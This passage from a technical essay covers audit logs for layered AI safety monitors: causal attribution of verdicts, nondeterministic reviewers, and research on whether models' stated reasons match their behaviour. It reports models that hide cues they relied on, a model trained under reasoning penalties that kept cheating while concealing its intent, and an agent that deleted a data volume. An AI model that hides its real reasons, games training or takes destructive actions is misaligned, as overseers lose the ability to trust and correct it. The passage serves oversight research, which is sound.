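The closest existing practice for the log itself comes from Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that evaluates policies written as code. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, each entry can contain a unique decision identifier, the policy the caller asked about, the revision of the policy bundle, the full input, the result and the time. These fields cover much of the list above for a fixed rule. Styra, the company that created OPA, lists a stated reason and an error as separate fields in its own product's log, so a reader can tell a failed evaluation from a refusal.

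An OPA policy may fetch data from another server while it runs, and that server may return different data later. OPA can store the inputs and outputs of such calls in the log entry, so that somebody can replay the decision with the data the policy originally received. An administrator can also have confidential data, such as passwords, erased from the log or replaced. The entry then lists the affected fields, so an auditor can see which fields were changed but cannot recompute a decision that depended on an erased one.

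OPA's decision log is weaker on completeness, because administrators can write rules that leave out whole categories of decision. One example in the documentation leaves out every permitted request to a particular service. Administrators can also cap the number of decisions logged per second, and OPA discards the excess. The cap takes effect when traffic is heaviest, which may well be when an agent is misbehaving. If an entry grows too large, OPA first removes the stored answers from outside sources, and the decision can't be replayed without them.

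A partial remedy uses the decision identifier that OPA returns to the program requesting a decision. If the mail gateway in the email example sent only messages that came with an identifier, and logged each identifier, an auditor could look for ones that appear in the gateway's log but not in OPA's.

### Recomputing the outcome

Take the purchasing agent's email again, with new settings. The classifier now flags a message at 0.50 or above, and it scores this one 0.62. The reviewer also returns a score, 0.81, against a threshold of 0.70. The two run side by side, and the law firm is still not on the barred list. The auditor's calculation is short:

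```
classifier_flags = (0.62 >= 0.50)                        // true
reviewer_flags   = (0.81 >= 0.70)                        // true

either_suffices  = classifier_flags or  reviewer_flags   // block
both_needed      = classifier_flags and reviewer_flags   // block
```

The first two lines check each recorded verdict against its score and threshold. The auditor then runs the version of the combining rule named in the record, compares the result with the recorded outcome, and compares that outcome with the gateway's entry. Because the combining rule is ordinary code, the result should match exactly. If it doesn't, somebody may have changed a score or overridden the outcome by hand, or the orchestrator may have been running a different version from the one it logged. A match shows that the record is consistent, but the monitors' owners could still have recorded false scores.

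Both combining rules lead to a block here, so nobody could tell from the outcome which one was in force. But which monitor was responsible depends on the rule.

### Which verdict made the difference

Lawyers call something a but-for cause if the result would not have happened without it. If both monitors must flag the email to block it, each flag is a but-for cause of the block, because removing either one would have let the contract through. If one flag is enough and both monitors flag the email, neither flag is a but-for cause, because either the classifier or the reviewer would have blocked the email without the other. Something still caused the block, so the but-for test is too narrow here.

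Halpern and Pearl designed their definition of actual causation, which the first section gave only roughly, for such cases. It starts from a model *M*, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of others, and a context *u*, the background facts. In the email example the combining rule is one of the equations. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions, and all of them share a structure. To count as the cause of an outcome φ, a set of facts *X* = *x* must meet three conditions:

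1. *X* = *x* and φ both actually happened.
2. Changing *X* to some other value *x*′ would have prevented φ, with certain other variables *W* held at certain values.
3. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ in the values at which an investigator may hold *W*. Halpern and Pearl's original definition allows values that never occurred, provided that *X* = *x* would still have produced φ in those circumstances. The investigator can therefore suppose that the reviewer had not flagged the email. In that case, the email is blocked if the classifier flags it and sent if it doesn't, so the classifier's flag is a cause. By the same argument with the roles swapped, the reviewer's flag is also a cause.

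Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter and also simpler. The investigator may hold other variables only at the values they actually had, written *w*\*, and the second condition becomes

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*\*] ¬φ

The condition is that φ does not happen when *X* is set to *x*′ and *W* is kept as it was. The reviewer did flag the email, so changing only the classifier's verdict would not have changed the outcome. Under the revised definition, each flag is therefore only part of a cause. The cause is the pair, because removing both flags would have let the email through and removing only one would not.

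An auditor could therefore report "both monitors caused the block" or "neither did by itself" from the same log, and each report would be right under its own definition. The disagreement is less serious than it sounds. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the revised definition is a cause under the two earlier ones, and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the revised definition. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and instead tries to show that one is useful. The sensible course for auditors is to name the definition they use and apply it consistently.

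A measure of how responsible each check was for the outcome is often more useful than a yes or no. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern defined the degree of responsibility of a cause as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If the outcome requires both monitors to flag, no other change is needed, so *k* is 0 and each flag has responsibility 1. If either flag is enough and both monitors flag, one flag must be removed before the outcome depends on the other, so *k* is 1 and each flag has responsibility 1/2. Halpern's revised definition treats the two flags in this case as a joint cause, and dividing 1 by the number of flags in it also gives 1/2.

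The same measure applies to votes. Suppose three monitors vote and two votes are enough to block. If the vote is 2–1, each vote to block has responsibility 1, because changing either would prevent the block, and the dissenting vote has responsibility 0. If the vote is 3–0, changing one vote would alter the outcome only if another had already changed, so each has responsibility 1/2. Unanimity therefore lowers the responsibility of each vote to block. Responsibility in this sense depends on how easily the same outcome could have occurred without a given verdict, not on how confident or correct the monitor was.

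This is useful when a block turns out to be wrong. Suppose the contract was harmless. If the classifier has responsibility 1, retraining it alone would have prevented the mistake. If it has responsibility 1/2, the company would also have had to correct the reviewer.

### When an earlier check has already decided

Now suppose the law firm is on the barred list, and the orchestrator applies the recipient rule first and stops as soon as that rule blocks the email. The classifier and the reviewer never run. If the log still contains "allow" for both, an auditor will conclude that two monitors examined a confidential contract and found nothing wrong with it. If they had run, they would have scored it 0.62 and 0.81 and flagged it. The company might retrain a classifier that had made no error, or keep the barred list because it believes nothing else would have stopped the email.

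The correct entry for each of the other two monitors is "not run", with the recipient rule's block as the reason. This entry also lets the auditor identify the cause correctly. The recipient rule is not a but-for cause, because if it had allowed the email, the other two monitors would have run and blocked it. But those monitors did not run, and Halpern's revision allows the auditor to hold that fact fixed. If the recipient rule had allowed the email while the other monitors stayed idle, nothing would have flagged it and the contract would have been sent. So the recipient rule's block is the cause. Its responsibility is 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, which counts only departures from what actually happened, because keeping the monitors idle is not a departure.

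Anthropic's weighted score needs a different treatment, because almost any refusal depends on both numbers. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.4 and −0.4 and an assumed refusal threshold of 1, a low enough value for either score would have prevented the refusal. Both scores are therefore but-for causes, but an auditor learns more from how far each would have had to fall. A drop in the probe's score from 2.4 to about 2.15 would have prevented the refusal, as would a drop in the classifier's score alone from −0.4 to about −0.71. The decision was close on both counts, which an auditor can work out only if the record has the raw scores.

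All these methods treat each verdict as a single fact. They can show that the reviewer's 0.81 affected the outcome, but not what in the email led to it. The next section covers experiments on whether a rationale can provide that information.

### Why a second run may give a different verdict

An auditor who doubts the 0.81 might send the same email to the same reviewer again. If the reviewer were a fixed rule, the second result would resolve the doubt. But a language model may return a different result, even when its operator has switched off random sampling so that it always picks the highest-scoring next token.

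Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such operations per token. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and every later token is then based on a different text.

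Rounding alone would give the same error every time if the additions always ran in the same order. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes research by the AI company Thinking Machines on why the order varies. Servers process requests from many users together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. According to Thinking Machines, the typical calculation contains no step where parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order would matter, though many engineers had blamed this for the variation. The same email could therefore get different scores from an unchanged reviewer on a busy Monday morning and a quiet Sunday.

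The effect can be large. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All the runs matched when the software performed the calculation in the same way whatever the batch size. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. Many different texts could lead to the same verdict, so a reviewer's verdict wouldn't necessarily change as often as the text. A score well above its threshold would probably stay above it despite most of this variation, but a score of 0.702 against a threshold of 0.70 might fall below it.

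So a mismatch on the second run is poor evidence that anyone tampered with the log, and a match does not prove that the first run took place. (A later section covers other methods for proving that a monitor ran.) A better test is to run the reviewer many times and look at the spread of scores. If the email scores between 0.78 and 0.84 in fifty runs, a recorded 0.81 is believable and a recorded 0.35 needs an explanation. Batch-independent software would make replays repeatable, but their score may still differ from the original if the original run did not use that software.

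The record should therefore store a language model's output when it arrives, as OPA does with an answer from an outside server. For the reviewer, the record should include the full output with its raw score, any random seed and the version of the software that ran the model, as well as the message, instructions, settings and model version that any rerun requires. Anybody can then recompute the combined outcome exactly from the stored scores, even if the reviewer's output varies between runs. Investigators can use the other stored details to test how the reviewer behaves.

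### A sample entry

The entry below covers the case where both monitors flag the email and one flag is enough to block it. It includes a person who reviews only the emails that a monitor escalates, to show how to record a check that did not run. The classifier's and reviewer's input hashes match the hash of the whole message, so an auditor can see that both received the attachment and the covering note. The hashes are shortened here. Each part names its writer. The entry has no field for responsibility because an auditor can calculate it from the other fields.

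```json
{
  "decision_id": "email-2026-12-04-000318",
  "action": {
    "type": "send_email",
    "requested_by": "purchasing-agent",
    "requested_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:02.118Z",
    "message_hash": "sha256:7c1e...a902",
    "writer": "harness"
  },
  "monitors": [
    {
      "name": "recipient_rule",
      "status": "completed",
      "started_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:02.121Z",
      "ended_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:02.122Z",
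      "input": "recipient address only",
      "input_hash": "sha256:b40a...17d3",
      "model_version": null,
      "prompt_version": null,
      "policy_version": "barred-domains-41",
      "raw_score": null,
      "threshold": null,
      "verdict": "not_applicable",
      "not_run_reason": null,
      "writer": "orchestrator"
    },
    {
      "name": "leak_classifier",
      "status": "completed",
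      "started_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:02.125Z",
      "ended_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:02.161Z",
      "input": "address, covering note, attachment",
      "input_hash": "sha256:7c1e...a902",
      "model_version": "leak-classifier-3.2.0",
      "prompt_version": null,
      "policy_version": "confidential-data-12",
      "raw_score": 0.62,
      "threshold": 0.50,
      "verdict": "block",
      "not_run_reason": null,
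      "writer": "classifier vendor"
    },
    {
      "name": "language_model_reviewer",
      "status": "completed",
      "started_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:02.126Z",
      "ended_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:04.870Z",
      "input": "address, covering note, attachment",
      "input_hash": "sha256:7c1e...a902",
      "model_version": "reviewer-2026-10-15",
      "prompt_version": "email-review-8",
      "policy_version": "confidential-data-12",
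      "inference_software": "server-build-5521",
      "sampling": { "temperature": 0, "seed": 4417 },
      "raw_score": 0.81,
      "threshold": 0.70,
      "verdict": "block",
      "full_output": "stored separately",
      "full_output_hash": "sha256:e5f8...30bc",
      "not_run_reason": null,
      "writer": "AI developer"
    },
    {
      "name": "human_reviewer",
      "status": "not_run",
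      "started_at": null,
      "ended_at": null,
      "input": null,
      "input_hash": null,
      "model_version": null,
      "prompt_version": null,
      "policy_version": "escalation-guide-3",
      "raw_score": null,
      "threshold": null,
      "verdict": null,
      "not_run_reason": "no monitor returned escalate",
      "writer": "orchestrator"
    }
  ],
  "combination": {
    "rule": "any single block is enough",
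    "rule_version": "2.1",
    "rule_code_hash": "sha256:19d6...c44e",
    "on_monitor_failure": "block",
    "outcome": "block",
    "decided_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:04.872Z",
    "writer": "orchestrator"
  },
  "enforcement": {
    "component": "mail gateway",
    "decision_id_received": "email-2026-12-04-000318",
    "message_hash": "sha256:7c1e...a902",
    "result": "not_sent",
    "confirmed_at": "2026-12-04T09:14:04.880Z",
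    "writer": "hosting firm"
  }
}
```

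## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons match its verdict

The sample entry stores the reviewer's full output, including its rationale that the contract lists confidential prices. An auditor can recompute the block from the stored scores but cannot confirm from the entry that the prices led to the score of 0.81. Researchers test this kind of claim by changing something in the input or in the model's reasoning, checking whether the answer changes, and comparing the model's explanation with the change they made.

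### Planted hints

Usually nobody knows the real reason for a model's answer, so there is nothing to check its explanation against. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, addressed this by giving models a cue that pointed to a particular answer. If a model gave that answer with the cue and a different one without it, the cue had changed the answer, and a complete explanation would mention it. The explanations often didn't. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that newer models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, also usually didn't mention the cues they had used.

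In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reran the test on three small models. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, metadata that gave an answer away, or black squares marking one of the options. For every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the explanations for a changed answer left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava think people read too much into such results, for reasons discussed below.

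The sender of an email could exploit the same weakness. If the covering note claims that the legal department has cleared the contract, the reviewer might allow the email because of that claim but write that the terms look standard. Nobody reading the log would know that the reviewer had relied on an unverified claim.

### Language models as judges of summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested language models as judges, a role closer to the reviewer's, and measured changes in the verdict separately from changes in the explanation. The models compared document summaries, which is not a safety task, but a company could test a safety reviewer the same way.

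Each judge read a document and two summaries, then preferred one or declared a tie and explained why in a few sentences. In most of the experiments a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers varied only the labels, which told the judge whether a language model or older sentence-extracting software had written each summary. They used five conditions:

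- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: the judge sees the correct labels.
- Flip: the judge sees the labels swapped.
- Placebo: the summaries carry official-looking badges that contain no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides with swapped labels, then sees the correct ones and may revise.

The "correct" labels are a convention for the paraphrased pairs, since one model wrote both texts.

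To measure shifts in the verdict, Tapwal and colleagues compared each labelled condition with the blind one. They added up the increases for all outcomes that became more common and calculated what share went to the outcome the label favoured. With correct labels, judges that gave a direct verdict scored 1.00, the maximum. The measure ignores the size of the shift, so if only the favoured summary gains, the score is 1.00 whether it wins 4 or 40 percentage points more often. With swapped labels, the same judges scored about 0. A judge that preferred anything labelled as a language model's work would have shifted towards the other summary when the labels were swapped, so something else about the labelled prompts may have pushed the verdicts in one direction.

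To compare explanations, the researchers kept only the cases in which the verdict was the same with and without labels. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the embeddings from the two conditions. The distance is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity, and runs from 0 for identical meanings to 1 for opposite ones. Tapwal and colleagues report values of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges' explanations changed substantially even when their verdicts did not. But a distance of 0.75 implies a cosine of −0.5, which is hard to believe for two short explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The reported values may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. The researchers also checked whether each explanation's wording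 was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral-7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label's description most often, in about 43% of cases.

The results are easier to interpret for two attacks that did not change the labels. One padded a summary with redundant text, and the other rewrote it in a more confident tone. The table compares three ways of instructing the judge and gives the range across five judges, all open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

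| | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent summaries called a tie, without labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed once the correct labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift in verdicts towards a padded summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echoed the padding, for example by praising detail | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

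"Criteria first" means the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This helped judges recognise ties, but it worked less well against padding than asking for a verdict straight away.

Proof-Before-Preference has three steps. First, the judge writes a note for each criterion, quoting the passages that support it, without giving a verdict. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. Finally, the procedure adds up the scores to rank the summaries, and the written justification has to refer to the notes.

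An email reviewer could work in the same way. It would quote the relevant passages, the orchestrator would store and hash them, and a second call would produce the score. The judge in the published prompt can still see the original texts while it scores, so only an instruction restricts it to the notes. A company could instead send the second call only the quoted passages. The score could then depend only on what the record contains, although the covering note could still influence which passages the first call chose.

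The benefits may also be smaller in practice, because some of the procedure's stability comes from declaring more ties. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, but a safety reviewer has to allow, block or escalate. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and no repeats with different random seeds. They also describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation, since a judge could ignore every label and still give the wrong reason.

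### Asking the model afterwards

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and treated the reply as a confession. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models the same kind of question in a setting where the researchers already knew the answer. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace that each model writes before replying, so that the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself.

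Each task asked for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appears in over 99% of normal answers to that request. The inserted sentence told the model to leave Einstein out and gave either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted the name). The researchers then asked the model why Einstein was missing. They used 50 requests of this kind and collected 100 answers per request for each model and type of reason.

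| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Inserted reason disclosed, extreme | Inserted reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

One sentence in the trace removed a near-certain item from most lists, so the trace does affect the answer. When asked about the omission, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a spread of fields. All three disclosed the plausible reason far more often than the extreme one.

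The disclosure rates are probably a little too low. Hao and colleagues counted a reply only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also describe asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered runs, which would include runs where the list still contained the item and the model had no omission to explain. With the plausible reason, that was 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists. Neither point could explain rates as low as 1% and 5%.

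A trace written before an action can therefore contain evidence that a later explanation omits. In this experiment, the trace contained the sentence that changed the list, and the later explanation usually left it out. If Cursor kept the PocketOS agent's reasoning from the moments before the deletion, that text would be more useful to an investigator than the reply Crane published.

### True reasons that mislead

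A stated reason can be true and still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied language models that explain decisions made by written rules, so the correct reasons were known exactly.

In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. The explanation from Gemma-4-12B gives the excess assets as the reason and cites the right regulation, but omits the home. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply, and be denied again because of the home.

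Arunkumar says an explanation gives recourse if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. Call each minimal set of facts that is enough for a denial a reason, and leave out the facts that define the request itself. If the reasons are *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ and Δ is the set of cited facts that the person may change, the explanation gives recourse exactly when

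Δ ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

The cited facts must include at least one from every reason. The housing case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, but the explanation cites only assets. If all the reasons shared a fact, citing that fact alone would be enough.

Arunkumar checked seven rule systems for access control and public benefits. In six of them, for at least 95% of the denials that had two or more reasons, addressing any single correct reason would not have reversed the denial. Twenty language models then wrote explanations. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one real reason, 37% would have left the person still denied after acting on them. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was no better than guessing at finding these failures. Three language-model judges did only slightly better than guessing when asked whether the reasons were true. When asked whether acting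 on the explanation would work, the strongest judge ranked a working explanation above a failing one 97% of the time, and the weakest did so 67% of the time.

Larger models did better. The frontier models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of denials with several reasons, but their average fell to 84% for denials with four or more reasons. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the denial raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%.

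The same problem arises in a layered safety system whenever a block is overdetermined, as when the classifier and the reviewer both flag the email and either flag is enough to block it. A notice that mentions only the classifier is true, but if the employee rewrites the attachment to pass the classifier, the reviewer will still block the email. The orchestrator already has the combining rule and every verdict, so it can compute the full list of reasons without asking a language model. Arunkumar recommends the same for benefit decisions. But this method can't explain the reviewer's own verdict, because no written rule connects the text of the email to the 0.81.

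### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think models' explanations should not be discarded. They argue that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model predicts heart disease in one patient and gives age as the decisive reason, a reader should be better able to guess its answer for a patient who differs only in age.

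They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features and, in most of the datasets, came from real data. Five other models tried to predict the tested model's answer to the second case. They always saw its answer to the first case, and they predicted once with its explanation and once without. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

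If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. An explanation that lowers accuracy has a negative gain.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy. But about 15% of explanations from the smallest model and about 7% from frontier models were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

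To test whether any sensible account of the answer would help as much as the model's own explanation, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, it was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. The difference is consistent across families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. Still, a model with no access to how the decision was made could provide around nine-tenths of the benefit. An auditor who finds a rationale helpful might therefore have found one from a competitor's model nearly as useful.

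Gains also varied by subject, from 42.8% for predicting diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. The gain may be nearer the lower end for a safety reviewer applying a broad policy to an unusual email, though the study did not test this. The models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues note that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

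A company could run this test on its own reviewer by pairing past emails with slightly altered versions and checking whether the stored rationales help predict the verdicts on the altered ones. An auditor could use the result to judge how much weight to give that reviewer's rationales in general, although any particular one might be among the misleading 7%.

### Omission and misstatement

Zaman and Srivastava object to the planted-hint tests for a different reason. A model's computation is spread over very many parallel operations, and a few sentences cannot describe all of it. An explanation that leaves out the hint may therefore be incomplete without being wrong about what it includes.

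They support this with three kinds of evidence. In the first, they took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced the whole text with an ellipsis. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one small model with the black squares. A related method makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For that same small model, it identified at least one step that mattered in half or more of the cases it could assess.

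The second kind of evidence comes from repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, this chance reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They interpret the increase as a sign that the model had been using the hint even when it didn't mention it. But the chance of at least one mention always rises with more attempts. If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A log normally contains one explanation, so at that rate its reader would not learn about the hint in 87% of cases.

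Their third method is the most informative, because it separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* and *c*ₕ be the reasoning the model writes in each case, and *p* the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

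The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every question set, so the written reasoning had passed on some of the hint's influence even though it never mentioned the professor.

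This is good evidence that written reasoning can affect a model's verdict, but it is less reassuring for an auditor. If the claim about the legal department steers the reviewer's reasoning but never appears in it, the auditor still won't learn that the claim mattered, whether one calls the rationale unfaithful or incomplete. But because a rationale can be incomplete without being unfaithful, the absence of a cue is poor evidence that the model tried to hide it.

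### What each experiment can support

These results seem to conflict partly because the experiments test different things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a chain from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning, then to its answer, and finally to a monitor's judgement. Faithfulness and monitorability can each hold without the other. Faithfulness concerns the link between the computation and the written reasoning, while monitorability is whether a particular monitor can detect a particular behaviour better than a simple baseline.

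In one study, three language models marked another model's analyses of software vulnerabilities. The markers had the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. For the main model, they gave exactly the right mark 42% of the time, while always giving the most common mark would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, they recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The markers, acting as monitors, failed for reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning.

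In the other study, a false appeal to authority changed a model's answers, and a monitor sorted all 22 test cases correctly into changed and unchanged. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning text added nothing to detection. About 73% of the selected traces mentioned the authority, but seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the appeal's effect all failed. Li and colleagues therefore leave open whether those mentions reflected what happened inside the model.

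The other experiments can be sorted in the same way:

| Experiment | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hints | Whether the text names a known influence | Whether the rest of the text is accurate |
| Tapwal and colleagues | Whether irrelevant cues change the verdict or the explanation | Which relevant facts produced the verdict |
| Hao and colleagues | Whether reasoning text changes the answer, and whether the model later discloses it | Whether reasoning that nobody has altered reflects the computation |
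| Arunkumar | Whether acting on an explanation of a written rule would work | Why a model reached its own verdict |
| Mayne and colleagues | Whether explanations improve predictions on average | Whether one particular explanation is right |
| Zaman and Srivastava, indirect effect | Whether the text passes on a hint's influence | What the text leaves out |

None of these tests shows directly that a rationale describes the computation behind its verdict. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who relies on reasoning text should state which links a conclusion needs and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. In the email example, the claim "the reviewer blocked this because of the prices" needs a link from the prices to the verdict. That link is assumed until someone reruns the review without the prices.

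### Training pressure and readings of internal activity

Training can change how closely a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on its tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intent, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the reasoning.

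A well-meaning company could cause the same problem, for instance by training its reviewer to write rationales that auditors approve of. Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could use their prediction measure as a training target. This would reward explanations for matching behaviour rather than penalise what the reasoning admits, but the developer would need a different test to find out whether the training had worked. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to mention planted hints, which would improve scores without making the reasoning more faithful. After any such training, earlier test results for the reviewer no longer apply, which is another reason to record the exact model version.

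Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into candidate words. In explanations that never mentioned the professor, they found places, often near the word "answer", where words from the hint ranked among the top five candidates. They call this a coarse view, which cannot show whether the written reasoning affected the answer.

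A translation of this kind is useful because the reviewer doesn't write it, but the tool that produces it can be wrong. A reading of a model's activations can also look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations to detect whether a model's reasoning had identified a vulnerability or traced the flow of data. The classifiers worked well, but others that saw only the text did about equally well, so the activations may have revealed little beyond what the model had just read. The researchers also removed the activation pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns, which is evidence of some causal influence, though not a large effect.

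A log should therefore record a translated reading as a separate entry, with the tool's version and the writer. The activation probe in Anthropic's two-stage classifier is different because its score helps cause a refusal, whether or not anyone can say what the score represents.

### Whether to log the reasoning text

The 2026 Singapore Consensus companion report on agents advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, deliberately leave raw reasoning out of their logging system. They record the action the model proposed (the tool and its arguments) and what happened next.

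Bindschaedler and colleagues give several reasons for not logging reasoning traces. Traces vary between providers and model versions, they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. Such a ban can rule out logging for a company that rents its reviewer. Privacy is also a serious concern, since a trace about the supplier contract may quote its prices. But the supplier contract itself contains the same prices, and Bindschaedler and colleagues already encrypt each event's content so that an operator can disclose one event at a time. They could encrypt the trace in the same way. The variation between traces seems to be a reason to store the text, because nobody can count on generating it again.

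The Singapore recommendation also has a weakness, because a trace can mention retrieved information that had no effect on a decision and omit information that did. The trace therefore cannot by itself document how retrieved information influenced the decision. An engineer who follows the recommendation literally might store the trace in a field called "reasons for decision", and later readers would assume that it contains the actual reasons.

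A middle course is to store the model's stated reasons, as Sardianos and colleagues propose, but never to record them as the cause of the outcome. This would have worked well in most of the experiments above. The invented explanations for Einstein's absence would appear in the log as replies to a question, so no one would have to delete or believe them. Investigators could still use the stated reasons as leads, and researchers could measure how well they predict behaviour.

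However, "never" is too strong, because Hao and colleagues showed by changing the trace that it was a cause of the shortened lists in their experiment. A record that could not express this would omit a real cause. The better rule is that text cannot establish its own causal role. It starts with the grade "declared", as in the scheme of Wang and colleagues, and only an experiment can change that grade.

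The entry should also record which kind of text it contains. Li and colleagues distinguish raw reasoning from a provider's summary of it and from an explanation written for users. A summary may leave out hesitation and corrections, and may be more coherent than the original. If the AI developer supplies only a summary, it should be labeled as a summary in the log.

For the email, suppose an auditor has rerun the review 50 times with the prices removed and 50 times with the word "urgent" removed from the covering note. The entry for the rationale might then look like this:

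```json
{
  "kind": "explanation written after the score",
  "text_hash": "sha256:2fa4...d816",
  "produced_by": "reviewer-2026-10-15",
  "writer": "AI developer",
  "stated_reason": "confidential prices without approval",
  "causal_status_at_logging": "declared",
  "later_tests": [
    { "change": "prices removed",
      "blocked": 48, "runs": 50, "writer": "auditor" },
    { "change": "word 'urgent' removed",
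      "blocked": 3, "runs": 50, "writer": "auditor" }
  ],
  "causal_status_after_tests": "unsupported"
}
```

The auditor's results appear beside the original text, so a later reader can see both what the reviewer wrote and why the auditor rejected it. The label won't help a reader who skips to the stated reason, and a later section covers an experiment on how readily readers overrate such evidence. It also doesn't help the employee whose email the system blocked, who needs the list of reasons computed from the combining rule and, for the reviewer's part, a change that someone has tested.

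## The Agent Flight Recorder: making later changes to a log detectable

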